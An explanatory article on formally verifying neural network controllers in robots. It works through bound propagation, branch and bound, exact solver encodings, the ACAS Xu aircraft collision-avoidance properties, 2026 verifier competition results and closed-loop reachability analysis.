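# Verifying trained neural networks in robots: the methods and the evidence they give

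## What does it mean to verify a neural network that controls a robot?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Engineers increasingly use neural networks to steer, balance and brake robots. To verify one is to prove that its behaviour meets a precisely stated requirement in every case within a stated range, including cases nobody has tested. Computer scientists have long done this for conventional programs and chip designs, and they call it formal verification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys how roboticists apply it to learned controllers. According to the survey, the complexity that lets a learned controller handle hard tasks also makes it difficult to interpret and to trust outside the conditions of its training.

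### A trained network is a fixed function

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as sensor readings, and passes it through a series of layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer $i$ turns the previous layer's output $\mathbf{z}_{i-1}$ into

$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sigma_i(\mathbf{W}_i\,\mathbf{z}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i).$$

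Training sets the weights, held in the matrix $\mathbf{W}_i$, and the biases, held in the vector $\mathbf{b}_i$. The activation function $\sigma_i$ is a simple nonlinear step. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such a step, the layers would reduce to one linear formula applied to every input. The network could not, for instance, ignore an obstacle beyond a certain distance and brake in proportion to its closeness within that distance. Each entry of a layer, together with its activation, is a neuron.

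Take a small wheeled robot rolling towards an obstacle. Its controller receives the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second, and returns a braking command $u$ in metres per second squared. Suppose training has produced a single neuron:

$$u = 2\max(0,\; 1 + v - d).$$

At 3 m and 1 m/s the sum inside the brackets is negative, so the robot keeps rolling. At 1.5 m the sum is 0.5 and the robot brakes at 1 m/s². Once training stops and the weights are frozen, the function is fully known and the same input always gives the same command.

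Anyone can read this network and see that it brakes when the distance falls below one metre plus a margin that grows with speed. This quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) includes a benchmark problem with a car-following controller that has five layers of 20 neurons. The controller has roughly 1,800 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards.

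### Where networks sit in a robot

The controller, or policy, is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings or state estimates into commands. The plant is the physical system it controls, or the equations that model that system in an analysis. For the stopping robot, the plant is two equations that hold until the robot comes to rest: the distance shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed falls at the rate $u$.

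The controller and the plant form a closed loop. The controller reads the distance and speed and issues a braking command. The robot moves under that command for a fraction of a second, which changes both, and the controller reads the new values. Each output therefore affects the next input, so a small error can shrink or grow from step to step.

Robots can also use neural networks outside the controller. A perception network, for example, takes a camera image and gives the controller an estimate of a quantity such as the distance $d$. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists networks that detect runway debris in camera images, alongside others that work inside a flight-control loop. Some designs combine perception and control, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric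 Transformations* (2025) is about controllers of this kind.

A network can also model how the robot moves. If nobody has good equations for how the robot slides on carpet, engineers can train a network on recorded motion to predict the next state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers systems that combine learned dynamics of this kind with learned controllers. An analysis of such a system has to account for both the controller network and the dynamics network, and the accuracy of the dynamics network is limited by the recordings used to train it.

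A neural network can also be part of the safety proof itself. The quantity $d - v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the hardest braking the robot can manage, is the distance left between the robot and the obstacle after an emergency stop. If the closed loop can never make this quantity negative, the robot never hits the obstacle, however long it runs. A function that supports an argument like this is called a certificate function. For complicated robots, nobody can write one by hand, so researchers train a network to serve as one, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) addresses how to check the trained network. Although a certificate network doesn't control the robot, an error in it can invalidate the safety argument for the networks that do.

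### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

If a programmer had written the braking rule by hand, the code might have a line that applies the brakes when the distance drops below two metres. A reviewer could trace the requirement to that line, and a tester could confirm that the tests had run it. Much of software assurance in safety-critical industries relies on this kind of tracing and test coverage.

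Tracing requirements fails for a neural network because the network's behaviour lies in its weights. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers link requirements, code and tests in both directions. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot do this for a learned model, because mapping its automatically tuned weights to specific functions is practically impossible. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute part of the problem to the requirements themselves. People use networks for tasks that are hard to describe exactly, and the requirements for such tasks typically cannot be broken down into low-level ones. For example, a developer can require a robot to stop for pallets, but nobody can define a pallet in terms of pixel values.

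*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a developer can still trace a requirement to training data and to test cases. But those links cover single examples, and the developer cannot show that the network meets the requirement in general.

Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the code that runs the network is little more than repeated multiplication and addition, and practically any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single random test input reached 100% code coverage. A tester could instead count every on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons as a separate path, but 100 neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) says that, depending on the activation function, the classical coverage criteria become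 either trivial to satisfy or almost intractable, and it recommends turning to formal methods.

Requirements still govern the system as a whole, but they are hard to apply to a network's trained weights. Practitioners and regulators both recognize this problem. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, argues that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that requirements-based assurance methods need significant changes wherever a design relies on learning.

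### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

What formal verification offers is a way to reason about the function directly, without understanding why each weight has its value. It starts from a specification: a precise statement of what must hold, over a stated set of inputs or starting states. For a network $\mathbf{f}$ on its own, Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

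Whenever the input lies in the set $\mathcal{X}$, the output must lie in the set $\mathcal{Y}$. For the stopping robot, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every distance from 0 to 1 m combined with every speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every braking command of at least 1 m/s². The sum $1 + v - d$ is smallest at the slowest speed and the greatest distance, where it equals 0.5. The command is therefore at least 1 m/s² everywhere in $\mathcal{X}$. This calculation proves the property for infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of trial runs could do without a further argument about the inputs between those tested.

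If the specification required 1.5 m/s² instead, the input $d = 1$, $v = 0.5$ would violate it, because the network's command would still be 1 m/s². A single such input, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the network does not meet the specification.

A person cannot find the worst-case input to a network with thousands of neurons by inspection. Instead, a program called a verifier tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network, usually by computing guaranteed limits on the network's values. It returns one of three results: the specification holds, it fails, or the check was inconclusive. The usefulness of these results depends on two properties of the verifier.

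A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when the specification is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed by replacing the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that contains it and is easier to compute. If the larger set lies inside $\mathcal{Y}$, the specification is proved. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the real outputs may still all lie inside $\mathcal{Y}$.

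Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 round of the ARCH competition for closed-loop verifiers, in which a program called CORA attempted a spacecraft-docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but the computed enclosure of possible states grew so fast that CORA returned "unknown", which is evidence of neither safety nor danger.

Unsoundness is a more serious defect than incompleteness, because people may stop looking for errors once they have a proof, even a false one. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reflect this. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero for answering "unknown" or running out of time. Time limits also make completeness less useful in practice, since a complete verifier that needs a year to finish is no more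 help than an incomplete one when the answer is needed today.

### A good network in a bad position

The braking specification above covers only the network, so the robot can crash even though the specification holds. If the robot starts 0.1 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s, the network commands a deceleration of 3.8 m/s², well above the required minimum. But this network never commands more than 4 m/s² when the speed is at most 1 m/s and the distance is not negative. Even at 4 m/s², the robot needs 0.125 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

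If the same robot starts 2 m away, it stops about 0.93 m short of the obstacle, according to the plant equations. The difference comes from the starting state and the plant, which a specification about the network alone does not cover.

A closed-loop specification says that, for all starting states in some set, the controller acting in its environment must produce trajectories that satisfy a requirement. Manganaris and colleagues put the methods they survey into this form. In the car-following benchmark, for example, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at about 32 m/s, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 m at about 30 m/s. The lead car then suddenly slows, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the network issues a new command every 0.1 s, and the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds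 at its current speed. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA proved this in about three seconds.

VNN-COMP covers the verification of networks in isolation, and a category in the separate ARCH competition covers closed loops. Closed-loop verification often uses a result about the isolated network as a component. That result alone is not enough to show that a robot is safe, because it doesn't account for how the robot moves.

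### Is it the right specification?

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. A verifier cannot check whether the specification is the right one, which is called validation. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the requirement "the distance never reaches zero" without doing anything useful. One of the ARCH benchmarks rules this out by requiring a mobile robot to keep clear of an obstacle for six seconds and to be inside a goal region at the end of them. The car-following specification is harder to validate, because it covers five seconds and one strength of braking by the lead car, and somebody who knows traffic has to judge whether that is enough.

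Part of that judgement concerns where and when the robot will work. A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which it is meant to function. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the standard SAE J3016, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For the stopping robot, the domain might be a dry, level warehouse floor and speeds up to 1 m/s.

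Under guidance from the University of York, developers of an autonomous vehicle should show that it operates safely within its defined operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In aviation, EASA wants a separate, more detailed operating domain for the learned component, because the conditions set for the whole system are too coarse to guide the choice of training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also requires this separate domain.

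Somebody then has to translate these conditions into mathematics, and at this step a proof can stop applying to the real robot. The speed limit is easily written as $v \le 1$. "Dry floor" becomes an assumption in the plant equations that the wheels deliver whatever braking the network commands. On a floor so slick that they can deliver only 0.2 m/s², the robot needs 2.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, but this controller does not begin to brake until it is 2 m from the obstacle. The robot hits the obstacle even though the proof about the equations remains correct.

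### The kinds of evidence

Proof is only one way to learn about a trained network. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers searching for failures, estimating failure probabilities, reachability analysis, explainability and monitoring during operation. It uses "validation" more broadly than we do above. Analyzing a network after training can give five kinds of evidence, each supporting a different claim about the stopping robot.

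| Evidence | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Proof over a set | For every distance and speed in this region, the braking command is strong enough. |
| Enclosure of trajectories | From every one of these starting states, the modelled robot stays clear of the obstacle until the stated time. |
| Statistical bound | Under conditions like those sampled, the chance of a collision is below this figure, at this level of confidence. |
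| Found failure | From this particular starting state, the robot hits the obstacle. |
| Inspection of internals | These neurons respond to the obstacle, and changing them changes the braking. |

Certificate functions belong with the first row because the proof covers a single step from every state in a region, and the mathematics of the certificate extends that result to all future time.

Searching for failures requires the least access to the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that search in simulation for a run that goes wrong, using only the inputs and outputs of the whole robot. These methods can be used even when the system is far too complex for proof. Engineers can reproduce and repair a failure found this way. But as Manganaris and colleagues stress, finding no counterexample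 guarantees nothing about the runs that the search did not try.

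## How can a property be proved for every input in a region?

The braking controller had a single neuron, so its weakest command lay at one corner of the input region and was easy to find. Two neurons already take more work. Consider a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, with the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose the specification requires $y \le 2.5$, perhaps because $y$ is a motor command and 2.5 is the motor's limit. At the four corners of the region, the output is 2, 2, 0 and 0. Checking the corners is enough to prove the property for this network, because the sum of two ReLUs is convex and a convex function has its maximum over the region at a corner. Most networks also subtract some neurons' values from others, so the largest output can occur anywhere in the region. Verifiers therefore use methods that don't depend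 on convexity, and this network is small enough to apply them by hand.

### Intervals and lines

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. The inputs of the two ReLUs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Each lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the result is inconclusive.

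The output never gets near 4. To reach it, both ReLUs would have to return 2 at once, which needs $x_2 = 1$ for one and $x_2 = -1$ for the other. Intervals don't record that both neurons take the same $x_2$ as input. In a deep network, this loss of information builds up from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each neuron with a linear function instead of a number. A ReLU is not linear, but it fits between two straight lines. If its input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

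$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. If $u \le 0$, the ReLU always returns zero, and if $l \ge 0$, it always returns its input $z$, so neither case needs an approximation. Researchers call a neuron stable in these two cases and unstable if its input can be either positive or negative.

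Both neurons in the example are unstable, with $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper line is $\tfrac12(z+2)$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2) = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels, as it should. The bound has dropped from 4 to 3, which is still too high to prove the property.

For deeper networks, the standard version of this method is CROWN, which works backwards from the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU values. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each with a negative weight with its lower line. It then substitutes the layer's weights and biases, which turns the bound into a linear function of the previous layer's values.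 Repeating this down to the inputs gives one linear function that lies above the network's output everywhere in the region. Its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function larger.

One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The lines at each neuron depend on that neuron's limits $l$ and $u$, so the verifier first has to find those limits, usually by treating each neuron in turn as the output.

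### Choosing the slope

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is free. Any value from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, but some values give much better ones. Suppose a second specification requires that $y$ never fall below $x_1$. Using the same $\alpha$ for both neurons,

$$y - x_1 \;\ge\; \alpha(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 = (2\alpha - 1)\,x_1.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side can be as low as −1, so the check is inconclusive. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the right-hand side is zero everywhere, which proves the property.

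α-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of gradient steps used to train networks. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the verifier unsound. But it doesn't improve the bound for the original requirement that $y \le 2.5$. Both neurons have positive weights there, so the bound depends only on the upper lines, which have no free slope.

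### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero, so the verifier can remove the approximation at a neuron by splitting the problem on the sign of that neuron's input and bounding each case separately. This method is called branch and bound. It works as follows on the example.

1. Suppose $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The first ReLU returns zero, so $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at most 2. This case needs no further splitting.
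2. Suppose $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The first ReLU returns $x_1 + x_2$. With the upper line for the second, the bound is $\tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1$, which still reaches 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$.
   - If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.
   - If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, then $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 \le 2$.

Every input falls into one of the three remaining cases, and each has the bound 2. The property is proved, with 0.5 to spare.

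A network with $n$ unstable neurons could need $2^n$ cases, and since the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, verifiers often need fewer cases because a branch ends as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property, as the first case did with one neuron still undecided. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the search as a tree, which the verifier extends until every leaf is either proved or yields a counterexample. The order of splitting greatly affects the number of cases, so verifiers use rules of thumb to pick the neuron that looks most likely to improve the bound.

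Splitting has a weakness when the bounds come from lines. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks in feedback systems, points out that linear bound propagation handles each neuron separately and so has no way to use the condition that defines a case. Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on $y + x_2$ in the case $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The first ReLU is zero, and the upper line for the second gives

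$$y + x_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2) + x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1.$$

Over the whole square, this reaches 2 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, but that point doesn't belong to the case because its inputs add up to 2.

The β-CROWN method corrects this by adding a term $-\beta(x_1 + x_2)$, with $\beta \ge 0$, to the upper bound. The term is never negative within this case, so the bound stays valid. Setting $\beta = \tfrac12$ cancels the part that depends on the inputs and lowers the bound to 1, the true maximum for this case. The verifier gives every split neuron its own multiplier $\beta$ and tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes. This technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, lets the verifier include the split conditions in the same fast backward pass as everything else, without a separate solver.

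### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes narrow each neuron's range, which brings the lines closer to the ReLU and makes some neurons stable. One rule that Li and colleagues describe multiplies each input's coefficient in the current bound by the width of its range, then picks the input with the largest product. In the example the bound was $x_1 + 2$, so the rule picks $x_1$. Cutting at $x_1 = 0$ gives a bound of about 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half again at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on all three boxes are below 2.5, which proves the property a second way.

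If the specification were $y \le 2$, which leaves no margin, splitting on neurons would still prove it in the same three cases. Splitting the input region would never finish, because in any box that touches the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the second neuron is still unstable and its upper line is slightly too high.

Splitting input ranges also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving every range of a five-input network produces 32 boxes, and doing the same for a camera image with thousands of pixels is impractical. For parallel runs, the verifier Marabou by default splits the input ranges only if there are ten inputs or fewer. Many robot controllers take only a few state variables as input, and Li and colleagues include input splitting in their recommended procedure for control problems.

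That procedure first searches for an input that violates the property. The verifier picks many starting inputs and moves each one step by step in the direction that brings the specification closest to failing, returning it to the allowed region whenever it leaves. If this finds a violation, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it computes bounds once without any splitting, and it uses branch and bound only if those bounds don't prove the property. During branch and bound, it keeps looking for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find.

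### Other enclosures

Boxes and lines are not the only ways to enclose a network's values. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a number of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its coefficient, so the link between them survives. In the example $z_1$ and $z_2$ are exact. At each unstable ReLU, the zonotope needs a new coefficient $e$ for the approximation error, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ becomes $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e$. The output is then

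$$y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2,$$

which lies between −1 and 3. A single forward pass thus gives both limits and an enclosure of all outputs at once. The upper limit is the same as before, but the lower one is worse than the 0 that intervals gave, because the zonotope's upper and lower edges at each ReLU have to be parallel. Every unstable neuron also adds a direction to carry through the remaining layers.

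Semidefinite relaxations are tighter. Let $h$ be the output of a ReLU with input $z$. Then $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$, since $h$ is always equal to either zero or $z$. These conditions contain products of variables. The relaxation replaces the products with the entries of a matrix and keeps only a weaker condition on that matrix, one that specialised solvers can handle. On the example this is enough without any splitting. Adding the product equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives

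$$(y - x_1)^2 + (h_1 - h_2 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2,$$

so $y \le x_1 + \sqrt2 \le 2.42$, which is just under the limit. The price is a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. Li and colleagues list semidefinite programming among the methods that typically scale poorly, because it makes little use of the parallel processing that graphics processors (GPUs) offer.

### Encoding the network exactly

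An older approach writes the whole network down as a set of constraints and gives it to a solver. Mixed-integer linear programming does this with ordinary linear inequalities plus some variables that must be whole numbers. In the encoding that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use, each unstable ReLU gets a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

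$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. Maximising $h_1 + h_2$ under these constraints gives the exact maximum, 2, and an input that attains it.

The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow everything up to the line $\tfrac12(z+2)$, so the solver starts from the same bound of 3. Next, it branches on the switches. It differs from β-CROWN mainly in solving a full linear program at each step, which is slower but can give a better bound.

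The limits $l$ and $u$ appear in the constraints, so the encoding works better when the bounds computed beforehand are tighter. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier of handwritten digits, trying to prove that small changes to an image never changed the answer. They computed rough interval bounds first, then tighter ones only where a neuron was still unstable. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average, and the solver did not have to search for the median image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those close to the image being checked, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

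*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also gives an exact answer, but by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The solver looks for a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for that input. In a search for an input with $y \ge 2.5$, it might try $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with neuron outputs of 2 and 0.5. These values satisfy the linear equations, but the second neuron's input is 0, so its output should also be 0. Lowering $x_2$ to 0.5 corrects the second neuron but makes the first one wrong, because its input is now 1.5 while its output is still 2. Correcting that output lowers $y$ to 2, which is below the target. After five repairs to the same neuron, Katz and colleagues'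 program stops repairing it and splits the problem into two cases by the sign of the neuron's input. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

Delaying the splits helped Reluplex outperform the general-purpose solvers of the time. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit each, Reluplex answered all eight within 93 seconds each. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three and timed out whenever it had to split. Tjeng and colleagues later found that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier. Much of the computing time in either approach goes to neurons whose sign is undecided, and good bounds settle most of these signs before the slow search begins.

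Reluplex's successor, Marabou, has changed in the same way. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still analyses cases but no longer uses the Reluplex repair procedure by default. At each step of the search, it now minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints and splits on the neuron that most affects this total. It also recomputes CROWN-style bounds at every step. Roboticists have used Marabou to look for states from which a navigation robot would drive in an endless loop.

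### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has since become the field's standard example. The system's developers had computed the right manoeuvre for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried about its size because certified aircraft computers have little memory, so as an experiment they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

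Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which that aircraft appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network.

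The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Six of them show the range of results and solving times in 2017.

| Property | What it requires | Result in 2017 | Average time per solved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold. | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. | Violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 | 38 minutes |
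| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". | Proved for 42 networks | 11 minutes |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn. | Timed out | – |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

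The developers responded differently to the two violated properties. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and they planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, was acceptable, so the specification was stricter than it needed to be.

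The verification competition VNN-COMP still uses these networks and properties. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on one, which makes 186 problems. In 2026 it allowed 116 seconds for each problem. In 2017, Reluplex had averaged more than 116 seconds on every property it could settle. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit in 2026, including the one for property 7, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47.

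Faster hardware explains part of this, since all three tools ran on a GPU. It can't explain all of it, because a tool called nnenum solved 183 of the problems on ordinary processors, though it got one other problem wrong. Splitting also made a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

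*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid controller for ACAS Xu that keeps small pieces of the original table alongside the networks. A verifier divides the input space into boxes and checks whether the network's possible advisories in each box agree with the table's. The controller can use the stored pieces of the table wherever the two disagree. In an earlier version of the design, these pieces took up at most 162 kilobytes.

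Each of these proofs covers one advisory at a time. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows one advisory after another avoids a collision.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the broadest comparison of current verifiers. The 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 problems in its regular track, and six more benchmarks in an extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The problems included aircraft advisories, image classifiers and malware detection. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose between a machine with many processor cores and one with a GPU. Tools that finished within the time limit earned no bonus for speed.

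When tools disagreed about a problem, the tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that broke the specification when the organisers ran the network on it. The organisers scaled each benchmark's points to give the best tool 100, so a tool that came first on every regular benchmark would have scored 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | Linear bounds with tuned slopes and split multipliers, branch and bound |
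| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | Several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | Zonotopes, splitting on inputs or neurons |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | Logical case analysis that learns from failed branches, with bounds |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | Star sets |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | Zonotopes, splitting on inputs and neurons |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | Linear bounds, branch and bound |
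| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | Star sets and zonotopes |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | Search for counterexamples, linear bounds without splitting |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | Branch and bound, automated testing |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | Star sets |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | Sampling and optimisation |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | Search for counterexamples, intervals with input splitting |

The star sets in the table are similar to zonotopes, but their coefficients can satisfy any linear constraints. This makes them more precise, but the tool must solve linear programs during verification. Unlike the other methods, SobolBox infers that a property holds from sampled outputs, so its "proved" result does not guarantee the property for every input in the region.

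Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, as they had the year before. The combination works well because the bounds for one case don't depend on those for another, so a GPU can compute thousands at once. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. Besides computing bounds, it adds constraints that rule out combinations of neuron signs, and for smaller networks it still calls a mixed-integer solver.

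α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked only seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. That year the α,β-CROWN team had added a step that discards the parts of a case already known to be safe. The team reports that this more than halved both the problem size and the running time when verifying learned stability certificates. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant.

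The extra techniques matter mainly for proofs, as a comparison with SuperSimple shows. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and the leader, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182, but SuperSimple completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A good search is often enough to find a violation, whereas most proofs need splitting. The comparison somewhat overstates α,β-CROWN's advantage, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks.

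The ranking is a less reliable guide to which tool suits a particular network. It partly reflects how many benchmarks each tool entered. CORA entered about half of them and came sixth overall, but it solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. Developers also know the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers from the 2021 and 2022 competitions and earlier research on 79 image classifiers, using the default settings as an ordinary user would. In one group of 2,500 problems with handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five verifiers that run on ordinary processors, but only 42 were solved by all five. For the three GPU-based verifiers, the figures were 2,308 and 948. An engineer whose verifier times out on a controller therefore has good reason to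 try another verifier before concluding that the property can't be verified.

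## How is the robot's whole control loop checked over time?

Each of the ACAS Xu proofs covers a single advisory. Proving that a property holds for every command may not establish where the robot ends up when it runs in a closed loop.

Take a robot on a straight track. Its position $x$ is measured in metres from a target, and each command $u$ shifts it:

$$x' = x + u.$$

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network always commands a move towards the target. The network could compute $u = -0.5x$, which halves the distance at every step, or $u = -2.5x$, which overshoots and leaves the robot 1.5 times as far away on the other side ($x' = -1.5x$). If the robot starts 1 m from the target, the first network brings it within a millimetre after ten steps, while the second leaves it nearly 58 m away.

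### Following every trajectory at once

Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead of single ones. Let $f$ be the plant's equations and $\pi$ the controller, so that the closed loop takes a state $x$ to $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. From a starting set $X_0$, the robot's possible states after each step are

$$X_{t+1} = g(X_t).$$

Li and colleagues note that computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a larger set that is certain to contain $X_{t+1}$, and start the next step from it. The method is sound by induction, because the first enclosure contains every starting state, and if one enclosure contains every state the robot can be in at that step, the next enclosure contains every state it can be in one step later.

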